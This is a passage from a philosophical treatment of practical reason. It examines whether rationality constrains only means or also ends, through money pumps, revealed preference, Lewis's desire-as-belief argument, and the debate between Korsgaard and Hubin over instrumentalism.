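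A cycle of preferences is still not a contradiction. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* explains that we are inclined to call a cycle inconsistent because we think the first two preferences "imply" a third, which contradicts the one the person has. But preferring A to B and B to C does not entail preferring A to C the way one proposition entails another. If it did, nobody could have cyclical preferences. Like means-end coherence, transitivity is a requirement on attitudes, and it needs a defence.

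### Money pumps and the spa

The usual defence is that other people could exploit someone with cyclical preferences. Suppose Mara prefers a concert ticket to a theatre ticket, a theatre ticket to a cinema ticket, and a cinema ticket to a concert ticket. She starts with the cinema ticket. A trader lets her swap it for the theatre ticket, then the theatre ticket for the concert ticket, and then the concert ticket for the cinema ticket, charging her a dollar each time. She now has the ticket she started with and three dollars less, and she would be willing to make the same trades again. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

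The argument assumes that Mara values money and does not look ahead. If she saw what the trader was doing, she could refuse the first swap. The argument also gives her the wrong kind of reason to abandon her cyclical preferences. The prospect of losing money is a reason to get rid of them, as it would be for a gambling habit, but they would be just as cyclical if she never met a trader.

Hubin brings out a further assumption with the story of Arnold, who visits a spa where each room costs a dollar to enter. After a hard day's work he pays to sit in the Jacuzzi, then to use the sauna, then to swim. The swim tires him, so he pays to get back into the Jacuzzi. Arnold has returned to where he started and paid at every step, but nobody would say that he had been cheated, because he wanted some time in each room and got it.

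Nothing in Arnold's behaviour distinguishes him from the victim of a money pump. Perhaps the trader's customer also enjoys owning each ticket for a few minutes. We think she has wasted her money only because we assume she cares about which ticket she ends up with, not about having each in turn. To know whether someone has traded in a circle for no purpose, we have to know what she values, and we can't learn that from her trades.

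### If preference is just choice

Some economists and philosophers have tried to avoid such questions by appealing to revealed preference. Hubin interprets this doctrine as the view that preferring A to B just *is* choosing A over B, or being disposed to. This is stronger than the claim that people's choices are good evidence of what they prefer, which the slogan "choice reveals preference" could also mean.

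The stronger doctrine makes expected utility theory impossible to violate. The economist Amartya Sen complained in 1977 that, on these definitions, "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency". Hubin replies that even inconsistency is no escape, because behaviour is part of nature and nature contains no contradictions. If Mara rows on Monday and takes the ferry on Tuesday, she may prefer rowing on Mondays. Some consistent set of preferences will always fit what she did, as one did for Arnold.

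A theory that nobody can violate gives no guidance. Hubin compares it to the king in *The Little Prince*, who commands only what is going to happen anyway, because he cannot bear disobedience. Korsgaard similarly objects that nobody could violate Hume's principle about means. But here the fault lies in the definition of preference, which has little else to recommend it. Behaviour alone does not show which features of a situation mattered to the person, so without further assumptions Mara's choice on Monday does not even help us predict what she will do on Wednesday.

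Preferences are better treated as attitudes that help explain people's choices but that people can also act against. Hubin describes Amelia, who keeps intentionally saying things that provoke conflict with her overbearing mother, although she doesn't want the conflict. A Humean can tell her that, given what she wants, she has a reason to stop.

### Maurice and his four outcomes

Even if preferences are attitudes, we have to decide what they are preferences between. In another of Sen's examples, a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. Given a big apple and an orange, you take the apple. Given an orange and a small apple, you take the orange. But given a big apple and a small one, you politely take the small one. These preferences look cyclic only if we ignore what your friend gets. Taking the big apple is ruder when it leaves your friend with the small one,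 so taking it and leaving an orange is a different outcome from taking it and leaving the small apple.

Broome argues that redescriptions of this kind leave the moderate Humean in an unstable position. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out his argument, which concerns a man named Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could only have gone to Rome. On his account there are four outcomes, which he ranks from best to worst:

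1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

This removes the cycle, but anyone can remove any cycle this way. Mara could say that having a concert ticket instead of a theatre ticket is one outcome, and having a concert ticket instead of a cinema ticket is another. If every such difference makes for a different outcome, transitivity rules out no preferences.

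Broome suggests two ways to restore its content. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but say that rationality requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference between them justifies a preference. Either way, reason has to determine which differences are worth caring about. A Humean denies that it can, since she thinks no preference is irrational on its own. Broome concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". If he is right, reason cannot even require consistency among our ends without also judging some of them.

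James Dreier replied in 1996 that the answer depends on what Maurice cares about. If Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he minds turning down an adventure, he is rational. If he has not noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or has noticed but does not care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, he is irrational. Dreier suggests testing this with a choice Maurice could never face, by asking whether he would rather go mountaineering or stay at home with Rome as the only alternative. If he would rather stay at home, this supports his claim that there are four outcomes.

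Mamou objects that Dreier's test gives the wrong results. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but her reason is that visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She loves skiing, and may well prefer the mountains to staying at home whatever the alternative was. If so, she fails the test, although her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Dreier could ask about every comparison of this kind, but people would then have to consider a great many imaginary choices to count as rational.

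Mamou replies that decision theory starts from a description of the outcomes and assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice may say that there are three outcomes or four, but not both. He is irrational if there are three but not if there are four. Moderate Humeanism is neutral about which description is correct, which is a question for a different theory.

That seems too modest, because a Humean who has no view about which description is correct can't say whether Maurice is irrational, which was the question. Dreier's basic idea is better than his test. What Maurice cares about is a fact about him, which he could misreport or be mistaken about. If he cares only about where he spends his holiday, his preferences are cyclical, however he describes them. Transitivity then rules out that combination of preferences without ruling out any one of them.

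Replying this way does mean conceding something to Broome. He distinguishes "practical" preferences, which are between options that someone could actually face, from other preferences. If some possible concern would always make sense of a pattern of practical preferences, no such pattern is irrational by itself, so we have to look at the person's other attitudes. But we already had to do this to tell Arnold from a money pump. Only Humeans who define preference as choice cannot answer Broome's argument, because they have no other attitudes to look at.

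### Could a desire be a belief about the good?

Reason could guide ends much more directly if desires were beliefs about what is good, or always matched such beliefs, because evidence about what is good would then be evidence about what to want. The American philosopher David Lewis argued that this view of desire conflicts with decision theory.

Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988) begins with a vote on an appointment to a philosophy department. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job. An anti-Humean says that your belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis answers that some desires are warm, like your desire to have Neiss as a colleague, while others are cold, like your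 desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move us too.

The anti-Humean might now say that the cold desire is nothing more than the belief about what would be good. To make this precise, Lewis uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people believe and desire the same things, namely propositions. P(A) is how confident someone is that A is true. V(A) is how desirable she finds A, and it is an average over the different ways in which A could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. With Mara's original utilities, for example, the desirability of "I row" is 0.54. The thesis that Lewis attacks is that, for any proposition A and any rational person, on a scale from 0 to 1,

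V(A) = P(A is good).

His first proof was complicated, but he gave a simpler one in 1996. It needs two assumptions besides the thesis. One is that people respond to evidence by conditionalizing, which means that on learning E, they become as confident of each proposition as they previously were of it given E. The other is that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. Philosophers call this second assumption invariance. The argument then runs as follows:

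1. Before someone learns A, V(A) = P(A is good), by the thesis.
2. After she learns A, its desirability is P(A is good, given A), by the thesis and conditionalizing.
3. By invariance, these two desirabilities are the same.
4. So P(A is good) = P(A is good, given A).

In other words, whether A is true must be irrelevant to whether A is good. The person might satisfy this condition to begin with, but ordinary learning can break it. Take Mara's brother, who is wondering whether she will come tonight and whether it would be good if she did. He gives each a probability of 1/2 and thinks that neither has any bearing on the other. A friend who knows the answers then tells him that at least one of the two is true. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, use news of this form to show the clash. With the brother's numbers, it looks like this:

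| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| She comes, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She comes, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She stays away, but her coming would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She stays away, and her coming would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that her coming would be good has risen to 2/3. But the probability that it would be good, *given* that she comes, is still 1/2, because the first two possibilities remain equally likely. According to the thesis, the brother should now desire her visit to degree 2/3, but only to degree 1/2 if he then learns that she is coming. By invariance, though, learning this should not change how much he desires her visit.

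The clash can be large. If the friend had said that the two were not *both* true, the probability that her coming would be good would have been 1/3, but 0 given that she comes. Hájek and Pettit (2004) therefore point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that it would not help to say that desires only roughly match beliefs about the good, or are proportional to them.

### Which assumption should go?

Hájek and Pettit notice that the proof treats "A is good" as the same proposition before and after the news. Suppose instead that "Mara's visit would be good" means "I approve of Mara's visit". The sentence's truth conditions then depend on the brother's attitudes, which may change with the news, so the two probabilities that seemed to clash may belong to different propositions.

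Lewis had foreseen this escape and thought it too easy, because if we can choose a new proposition for each state of mind, we can almost trivially find one with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit reply that some respectable moral theories determine which proposition to use. Suppose that the right act for Mara is the one with the greatest expected goodness, calculated from her own probabilities. Whether it is right for her to row then depends partly on her state of mind, even if goodness itself doesn't. This seems to avoid the proof. It works less well for "good" than for "right", because if each speaker is only reporting approval, two people who argue about whether the visit would be good are not contradicting each other.

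Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance. They explain that in Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is usually taken to be its value as news, and something already certain is not news. For example, people who are almost sure they will survive the day are not thrilled to hear that they will. Suppose the brother values Mara's coming exactly 1 more than her staying away, and we set the value of no news at 0. If he thinks she is as likely to come as not, her coming has a desirability of 0.5. If he is 90% sure she will come, its desirability is only 0.1, and once he is certain, it is 0.

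This interpretation is natural for desire, but it makes Lewis's thesis hard to believe. Everything someone is certain of has the same news value. If the brother knows that Mara has arrived and that her boat has sunk, he must desire the two equally, and by the thesis he must be equally confident that each is good. Bradley and Stefánsson say that the ranking of possible worlds by goodness can stay fixed while the numbers change, because the numbers only measure how each possibility compares with what one expected. But then "good" in the thesis means something like "better than expected", which few anti-Humeans had in mind.

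Another way to avoid the proof is to replace Jeffrey's theory, which treats an act partly as evidence. If the ferry office sells tickets only when the forecast is good, then buying a ticket is evidence of good weather, and in Jeffrey's theory this makes buying one more desirable. Causal decision theory counts only what buying the ticket would bring about. Byrne and Hájek argue in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that Lewis's objections fail if we measure desire causally, according to Williams's *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010). Williams replies that versions of the argument still succeed under some formulations of causal decision theory, and that the one formulation that blocks them is objectionable for other reasons.

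Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep both the thesis and invariance but restrict what people can learn. They treat each possible world as a pair, made up of all the facts and all the truths about value, and suppose that a person's beliefs about the facts are independent of her beliefs about value. Learning a plain fact, such as that Mara is coming, then never changes how confident she is that something is good, so the clash cannot arise. The friend's news caused trouble because it mixed fact and value. Bradley and List think that when fact and value are connected, we should expect people's evaluations to change as they learn what is true, so we no longer have any reason to insist on invariance.

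This shows that the thesis is consistent, but few people's beliefs are like this. If someone whose judgment Mara trusts has booked the same ferry, she may reasonably take this as a sign that the trip is worth making. Bradley and List do not suggest that we can always separate fact and value so cleanly.

A simpler objection to the thesis does not depend on invariance or on the choice between theories of decision. In an example from Bradley and Stefánsson, you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally sure about Bob. You also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. If the thesis were true, you would have to be about twice as confident that saving both would be good as that saving one would be, but no probability can be greater than 1. By the same reasoning, with six friends in the water,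 your confidence that saving a particular one would be good could be at most 1/6.

The thesis wrongly equates how *likely* something is to be good with how good it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes instead that a rational person desires things to the degree that she *expects* them to be good. To calculate this, we multiply each degree of goodness something might have by the probability of that degree, and add up the results. Saving both friends can then be twice as desirable as saving one, even though you are almost certain that each act would be good.

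Broome thinks that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept this, and that it is consistent with decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson derive it from Jeffrey's formula, assuming that worlds can be sorted by how good they are. They add that a world's level of goodness must be able to change as people learn things, because otherwise invariance would return. Humeans and anti-Humeans can still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is.

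Lewis's argument therefore does not settle the main dispute. Given his assumptions, it rules out one equation between desire and belief, but it does not show that beliefs about value have no rational bearing on what people want. Even if the equation were true, it would not refute Hume's followers. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the equation concerns only rational people, and that Humeans such as Michael Smith allow that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs.

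Suppose Mara isn't sure how bad it is to arrive wet, and thinks it equally likely that arriving wet is good to degree 0.6 or 0.4. Its expected goodness is 0.5, so she should take the ferry. If she became convinced that 0.6 was correct, she should row. The calculation is the same whether she has found out something about what matters, as an anti-Humean can say, or how much she would mind, as a Humean can say.

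## Whether a requirement about means can be the only one

Humeans and anti-Humeans can make the same calculation about the ferry and the rowing boat because they agree that Mara should choose suitable means. Many Humeans think that practical reason requires nothing more of her. In her 1997 essay, Korsgaard argued that this view is incoherent because nobody can be required to take the means to their ends unless there are also ends they ought to adopt.

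### A dilemma inside a dilemma

Hubin, who defends the Humean view, presents the argument as two dilemmas, one inside the other. The outer one concerns what a person's ends are. Suppose first that they are whatever she actually pursues. Mara announced that she was going to the island, but she spends the evening on the sofa and never books. If her conduct determines her ends, her end is an evening on the sofa, and she takes effective means to it. Nobody could then fail to take the means to her ends, so a principle about means could not guide anyone. Defining preference as choice has the same result.

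Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, explains what is missing by separating mistakes from what she calls true practical irrationality. Someone who adds vermouth and olives to white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, is like the traveller with the out-of-date map: only her factual judgment needs correcting. If every failure to take the means were like this, the principle would merely describe how beliefs about means affect people. "You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would be a prediction that you would want to go if you understood what was at stake, rather than a recommendation.

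Hubin accepts most of this but doubts that a norm must be one we could break. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which they did not know were fake. A volunteer who refused because he thought it wrong to harm innocent people was following a norm he could not have broken, since pressing the button would have hurt nobody. In Hubin's view, a norm is idle when someone has fitted it to what people will do anyway, as the king in *The Little Prince* does.

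A Humean should therefore say that a person's ends can differ from what she pursues, but this creates a dilemma. If Mara's ends are the things she has reason to want, then reason judges ends, which the Humean set out to deny. If her ends are instead what she "really" wants, as opposed to what attracts her at the moment, Korsgaard replies that the Humean needs more than this psychological distinction. He must add that "a person ought to pursue what he really wants", even when something else tempts him, and this is not a claim about means.

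Korsgaard's lecture on egoism shows how easily we can add a principle about ends without noticing. People say that an addict does not really want heroin, although in one familiar sense he obviously does. Korsgaard suspects that they say this because they think it irrational for him to want heroin, which is a view about what his ends should be. Saying that he would be more satisfied overall without the drug does not help. An addict who finds a dealer has taken the means to one of his ends. If he ought to have put his health first, that is because of some principle for choosing *between* ends, which a requirement to take the means to one's ends does not include.

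### An "ought" that holds whatever we want

The American philosopher Jean Hampton made a related argument. Mara ought to book the ferry only because of her end, but the requirement to take the means to one's ends applies to people whether or not they want to meet it. Mara would be just as irrational for failing to book if she didn't care about being good at pursuing her ends. Many philosophers distrust morality because they find it mysterious that an "ought" could apply to people regardless of what they want. Hampton answered that the means-ends "ought" these philosophers rely on is just as mysterious.

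Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, puts the point in terms of Kant's distinction between hypothetical imperatives, which depend on having some end, and categorical ones, which do not. "You ought to exercise" applies only to people who have an end, such as health, that exercise serves. But "If you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise" applies to everyone with a body like ours, whether or not health is one of their ends. The general principle of taking the means to the ends one wills applies unconditionally to all rational beings, so it is not itself hypothetical. Thomas Hill, another interpreter of Kant, still calls it hypothetical because it gives no specific instructions until we know the person's ends. This is partly a dispute about a label, since Hill agrees that any fully rational person would follow the principle, whatever she desired.

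How much this proves depends on a distinction between norms and the reasons they supply, which Cullity and Gaut (1997) draw in *Introduction*, the opening essay of the volume where Korsgaard's paper first appeared. They compare the norm about means with modus ponens. Modus ponens binds people whether or not they were inclined to believe the conclusion, and the norm about means binds them whatever they feel about the means or the norm itself. So the norm applies to everyone, but what it gives Mara reason to do still depends on what she is after. A moral norm, by contrast, is supposed to give people reasons that do not depend on what they are after.

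A Humean can therefore accept one norm that holds regardless of desire and ask for an argument before accepting a second. Cullity and Gaut find this position in Bernard Williams, who argued that people's reasons depend on their existing motivations. Williams counts reasoning about means as part of what it is to deliberate rationally, so he already treats the norm about means as binding on everyone. Hampton's argument succeeds only against people who reject morality because they think no norm could bind us regardless of what we desire.

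### The man who turns on radios

Korsgaard's inner dilemma raised the question of how a person's wanting something could make it true that she ought to pursue it. Warren Quinn sharpened this question with the example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man is not trying to hear music or the news. Quinn could not see how this state gave him any reason to turn on radios, even when he would lose nothing by it. If desires are states that dispose us to act, it is hard to see how they could give us reasons either.

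Hubin agrees that the man has no reason, but denies that a desire is just a disposition. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings and to become tongue-tied in front of celebrities, and nobody infers that they value doing so. Quinn himself described the disposition as only one element in wanting something. Suppose the man also regrets every radio he has to leave off and is delighted whenever one comes on. Hubin suspects that this would not have persuaded Quinn either, because we can still ask why these further facts about the man's psychology should give him a reason.

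With the additions, the man begins to look like someone with an eccentric hobby, and a kind friend might leave a radio off for him to turn on. But this does not settle the matter in the Humean's favour. We may think he now has a reason because his delight is worth having, and someone who believes that pleasure is good whatever anyone wants could say the same. To test the Humean view, we would need a man who valued turning on radios for its own sake and got no pleasure from it, and people's intuitions about him would probably follow the theories they already hold.

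### Where reasons start, and how they pass to means

In reply to Korsgaard and Quinn, Hubin separates two theses that neo-Humean instrumentalism combines. The first, which he calls pure instrumentalism, is that reasons pass from ends to means. The second, which Stephen Darwall had called the desire-based reasons thesis, is that reasons start from the agent's desires, or from what she values for its own sake. Someone who thinks that suffering is bad regardless of what anyone wants can accept the first thesis and reject the second.

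Both sides need some version of the first thesis, though it is hard to state exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying there would get him to the job, but it would cost more than he would earn, so presumably he ought not to fly. Means to means raise a similar problem. Kenny has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette, so he has reason to bake a loaf. He could do that by baking a giant loaf, but this would use up all the flour and leave him without a cake. These puzzles arise regardless of where the reason for the end comes from.

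Pure instrumentalism could not be the whole truth about reasons, however we refine it. If there were no reasons for any ends, there would be no reasons to pass on to the means, and nobody would have a reason to do anything. The Humean therefore needs the second thesis, which is not about means.

Hubin applies the two theses together in a second version of the Amelia case. In the first, Amelia had conflicts with her mother that she did not want, so a Humean could criticise what she *did*. In the second, she has stopped making provocative remarks and is pursuing harmony, hoping it will eventually make her mother less overbearing and so lead to a healthier relationship, which is what she wants most. In fact, only standing up to her mother would have this effect, so a Humean can also criticise what Amelia *pursues*. She need not have been irrational, since all her evidence may have favoured harmony,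 but people who ask for advice want to know what will achieve their ends, not just what it would be reasonable to believe will achieve them.

This version answers part of the inner dilemma. Amelia's pursuits are everything she sets out to bring about, and her ends are the things she values in themselves. We can tell these apart without judging whether a healthy relationship with her mother is worth wanting.

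Hubin also considers a case in which the relationship is beyond repair and Amelia knows it. As long as she values it for its own sake, she cannot stop working at it, and she neglects everything else she cares about. She would then have a reason to rid herself of this final end if she could do so without too much trouble. A Humean can recommend this, but cannot say that the end is irrational in itself. Hubin thinks that a critic who insists that a Humean must be able to say this is asking the Humean to give up the theory, not testing it against neutral standards.

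Korsgaard also complains that "a person ought to pursue what he really wants" is a further norm. Hubin first responds that this norm only restates the neo-Humean thesis, and he borrows David Lewis's remark, made in another context, that "what is already there cannot be added". That is a fair description of the theory, but Hubin grants that the thesis is not an instrumental principle. Korsgaard is right that nobody can believe *only* that reasons pass from ends to means and also believe that people have reasons.

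### Hubin's comparison with law

A harder version of the complaint is that an end can't supply a reason unless there is a reason for the end. Hubin sets out three claims that a neo-Humean may be tempted to make:

1. Whatever practical reason endorses, it endorses as a means to the agent's ends.
2. Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
3. Nobody can judge an end to be rational or irrational in itself.

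Together, the claims imply that practical reason endorses nothing. Korsgaard would reject the third claim, while Hubin rejects the second. He defends this by comparing ends with the foundations of a legal system.

Legal positivists hold that law is purely a human product. On their view, a statute is valid if a legislature passed it in accordance with some more basic law, and that law may be valid because of another. This chain must end in a most basic norm. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that this norm had to be valid too, or it could not make the others valid, and he said that we presuppose its validity. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this was confused. He held that the basic rule of a legal system defines what counts as valid in that system and is itself neither valid nor invalid. It is the basic rule because people accept it. He compared Kelsen's view to saying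 that we assume, but can never prove, that the standard metre bar in Paris is the right length.

Hubin thinks that critics of neo-Humean instrumentalism repeat Kelsen's error. On his view, what Amelia values in itself is a brute fact about her, neither rationally advisable nor inadvisable. For an action or plan to be rationally advisable is just for it to be suitably related to such facts. So she can have reasons to pursue the means even if her ends have no rational standing of their own.

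The comparison also reveals a drawback of Hubin's view, which he accepts. Someone can have a legal reason to do something and rightly think it unimportant in deciding what to do. Similarly, Hubin would urge people with the fundamental values of the Nazi party to act against the reasons they have in his sense. Calling an action rationally advisable means assessing it from the agent's own evaluative point of view, and we often have cause to assess actions from other points of view.

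This shows that neo-Humean instrumentalism is coherent, but it does so by making the theory much less ambitious than the claim that practical reason extends only to means. Suppose Mara is wondering whether to leave her sick friend and catch the ferry. If she learns that leaving would best promote what she values, she may still ask whether to leave, and Hubin does not claim to answer that question. He reserves the word "rational" for one kind of assessment, which does not show that other kinds have less authority over what she should do. A Humean might argue that they do have less, or that no kind has any special authority, but either claim would need a defence that the comparison with law doesn't supply.

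Korsgaard's conclusion also goes beyond her argument, though in the opposite direction. Even if the Humean needs the norm that people ought to pursue what they really want, this norm does not pick out any end that everyone must adopt. Her argument also concerns *reasons*, which need a source if they are to pass from an end to its means. Means-end coherence, understood as a wide-scope requirement, doesn't pass on reasons, so it applies to Mara even if nothing counts in favour of her trip. There may be other requirements of coherence, but they need not require anyone to have particular ends.

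### A tortoise who will not take the means

A different argument seems to give means-end reasoning a special place. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 story, a tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but he will not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds the premise that *if* the first two statements are true, the third must be true. The tortoise accepts this too and still refuses the conclusion. Achilles could keep adding such premises forever without success, because the tortoise will not apply modus ponens, and accepting it as another premise does not make him apply it.

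Someone might want to reach the island and believe that she must book the ferry, yet not intend to book, because she does not apply means-end reasoning to her ends. We might try to give her the further end of being instrumentally rational, and she might adopt it. But to act on this end she would have to take the means to it, which is the very thing she doesn't do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, she is no closer to booking than before.

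The philosopher Peter Railton uses this result against a sceptic who asks, "Why should I comply with the norms of practical rationality?" Railton replies that the sceptic seems to be asking whether compliance would serve his ends, in which case he is already committed to means-end reasoning. Railton adds that the sceptic cannot treat this commitment as another end that he could drop whenever he liked, because if it were only an end, he would need something else to make him act on it.

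According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ralph Wedgwood's work suggests that the sceptic can avoid the regress by regarding means-end reasoning as a capacity he exercises and not as an end he has. But he can still ask why he should exercise the capacity. Having it does not answer that question, since people have many capacities they would do better not to use. Railton's first point is doubtful too. Someone who asks why he should be rational may want to know what, if anything, justifies rationality, and not whether it would benefit him. Raz asks the question in this sense when he calls the requirement a myth.

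James Dreier draws a conclusion more favourable to Hume's followers. His rule about means says that if you desire something and believe that acting in a certain way will get it for you, you ought to act in that way. Anyone who follows this rule can gain a reason to obey another rule, such as a moral one, by acquiring a desire that obeying it would satisfy. But Ann, a woman in Dreier's example, does not follow the rule about means, and no further desire will give her a reason to start, because showing her how to get what she wants would not affect what she does. Dreier thinks instrumental reason differs from morality in this way, since we could not have reasons of any kind without it.

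A principle we reason *with* differs from a premise we reason *from*, but many of the principles we reason with may be indispensable in this way, and the regress does not show that there is only one. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, questions the common view that reasons to pursue our ends are automatic while moral reasons need further support. He compares these reasons with reasons for belief. Formal methods of reasoning can only work on beliefs we already have, so we must get some beliefs in another way. In Jollimore's view, someone who doubts that scientific evidence is a good guide to the truth may be unreasonable without being strictly irrational, and the same may be true of someone unmoved by moral reasons.

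We reason about the world from evidence as well as by deduction, even though a person can ignore evidence without contradicting himself. Nobody infers from Carroll's story that deduction is the only way to reason about the world, and it would be equally hasty to infer from the practical version that practical reason consists only of taking means.

Korsgaard agrees with Dreier that the principle about means is not an ordinary premise, but she does not think this sets it apart from morality. She criticises rationalists for being unable to explain how the principle could motivate anyone, and the regress suggests why they would find this hard. If the principle were simply a truth that Mara believed, she would still need to apply it to what she did. Korsgaard therefore counts it among the principles of the logic of practical reason, which we use to work out what to do from our situations and desires.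 She puts Kant's categorical imperative, the principle of acting only on maxims that one can will as universal laws, in the same category. If she is right, the regress gives the Humean no advantage over the moralist, since we could not treat either principle as just another end.

### Willing an end as committing oneself to the means

If neither a desire nor an independent truth makes the principle binding, Korsgaard still has to say what does. She starts by distinguishing willing an end from merely wanting it. As Wallace explains her view, to will an end is to commit oneself actively to bringing it about, and anyone who does this commits herself to the means she believes necessary. The demand that Mara take the ferry is part of her decision to go to the island, so its authority over her comes from her own will. This is what Korsgaard means when she says the requirement rests on the agent's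 autonomy.

On this account, to commit to an end is also to endorse it. Mara will meet distractions on the way to the harbour, and Korsgaard thinks she can stay committed only if she can tell herself why she is going. The answer should be "something better, moreover, than the fact that this is what I wanted yesterday". For Korsgaard, a person who wills an end must see it as something she has reason to pursue, so she cannot accept the principle about means without accepting some principle about what is worth pursuing.

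Wallace objects that people often commit themselves to ends they do not endorse. In a spiteful mood, someone resolves to burn all his roommate's books and sets about doing it, without believing that this is at all justified. Korsgaard worries that if choices did not involve accepting general principles, we could not tell a person's choices from forces that merely act on him, because a choice must be something he could fail to carry out. But the book-burner's plan is general enough for him to fail at it, for example by forgetting the cookbooks in the kitchen, and it does not include any principle about what is worth doing.

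Someone might reply that the book-burner judges his action to be bad but still commits himself to its being good in some way. Wallace answers that this supports his point, because if a person can judge one thing and commit himself to another, committing oneself involves something other than accepting a judgment about what is good.

Korsgaard also considers what she calls a heroic existentialist, who chooses an end without thinking that anything independent of his choice makes it good. She thinks he must at least regard the choice as giving him a reason. Wallace doubts even this. The book-burner can tell himself that he has resolved to burn the books, and this may be enough to keep him going without seeming to him to justify anything. In any case, the existentialist's principle, "Pursue what you have chosen", would not require anyone to choose any particular end, since it applies equally to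 visiting one's brother and burning books.

Belief seems to differ from choice. Saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is paradoxical, whereas saying "I really ought to stay at home, but I'm going to go out" is an ordinary confession of weakness. Wallace takes this to show that believing something commits us to its truth, but choosing something does not commit us in the same way to its goodness. Korsgaard's account relies on treating belief and choice alike.

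The objection has limits. Wallace admits that an intention that conflicts with one's judgment is a poor basis for long-term plans. It would be odd for someone to say he intends to watch a game at home next Saturday when he firmly believes he should spend the day at the office, because he would be hoping not to carry out his own plan. Distractions are also more likely than other obstacles to end such an intention. If the book-burner became interested in a football match on television, he would almost certainly stop, since his spite would have faded. But someone who has decided, against his better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight may keep going after finding one shop closed and another sold out.

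The requirement about means applies to the man looking for rum too. If he knew that only one shop was still open, and was still determined to have the rum, it would be irrational for him not to go there, even though he thinks he should not be buying rum. Wallace concludes that the requirement comes with commitment to an end, whether or not one endorses that end. This keeps the more convincing part of Korsgaard's account, that willing an end involves a commitment that wanting it does not. But it removes the part that was supposed to show that a requirement about means leads to requirements about ends.

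Even the convincing half has trouble with single lapses. Suppose that Mara fails to book just this once. If willing an end *guarantees* that one wills the means, she has not willed the end, so she has not broken the requirement, and the principle rules nothing out, like the one Korsgaard criticised in Hume. Perhaps willing an end instead commits Mara to the means, as a promise commits someone to keeping it. She could then will the end and still fail, just as people break promises they have really made. But we would need to know why a commitment to an end binds her on each occasion. Someone who gave up every project at the first distraction would plausibly not have a will at all, but it does not follow that there is anything wrong with giving in once.

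Finlay turns this difficulty into a general argument against any norm of reason about means. He sets two conditions for such a norm. The first, possible violation, is that people must be able to break it. The second, reasonable expectation, is roughly that we can expect rational people to comply. He concludes that the versions proposed by Henry Sidgwick, Hampton and Korsgaard each meet only one of these conditions. If people merely wish for an end, they can easily neglect the means, but we have no right to expect them to take those means. If they intend the end, we can expect them to take the means, but on Finlay's account of intention they could not fail to do so.

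If Finlay is right, Hampton's argument fails at the start, because no norm about means binds people whatever they desire. Finlay instead proposes that particular requirements to pursue means depend on desires. But he would have to treat the man looking for rum as he treats the hotel guest. He would have to say that if the man sits in his car until the last shop closes, he has stopped intending to buy the rum, even if he then calls himself an idiot.

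## How ends themselves can be reasoned about

Even if a requirement about means does not commit Mara to any particular end, thinking can still change her ends. It can do so in several ways, and a Humean would have to give up more to accept some of them than others.

### Giving up one end for the sake of another

Suppose Mara wants to beat her brother at chess for its own sake. She cares much more about being on good terms with him. But as long as she cares about winning, she sulks when she loses, and most of her visits end in a quarrel. Playing less often wouldn't help, because she would only mind each defeat more. She decides she would be better off not caring about winning, and plays without keeping score until the wish to win fades.

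This is reasoning about means, although Mara loses a final end as a result. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, points out that we can justify some ends, but not a final end, by showing that they serve a further end. Mara has instead assessed *having* the end, which has effects like any other state of mind. As in the case of Amelia and her mother, a Humean can approve of this without finding anything wrong with wanting to win.

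Often a person need not give up the weaker end. In an example from Wallace and Kiesewetter, someone puts professional success ahead of leisure because it matters more to him, but he may go on wanting leisure. In both cases the stronger end prevails. If Mara had cared more about winning than about her brother, then by the same reasoning she should have stopped minding the quarrels.

### Williams on reasoning from existing motives

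Bernard Williams gives deliberation a larger role in *Internal and external reasons*. He starts from a person's "subjective motivational set", which contains loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires in the ordinary sense. On his view, someone has a reason to do something only if what he later called a sound deliberative route leads to it from their existing motives.

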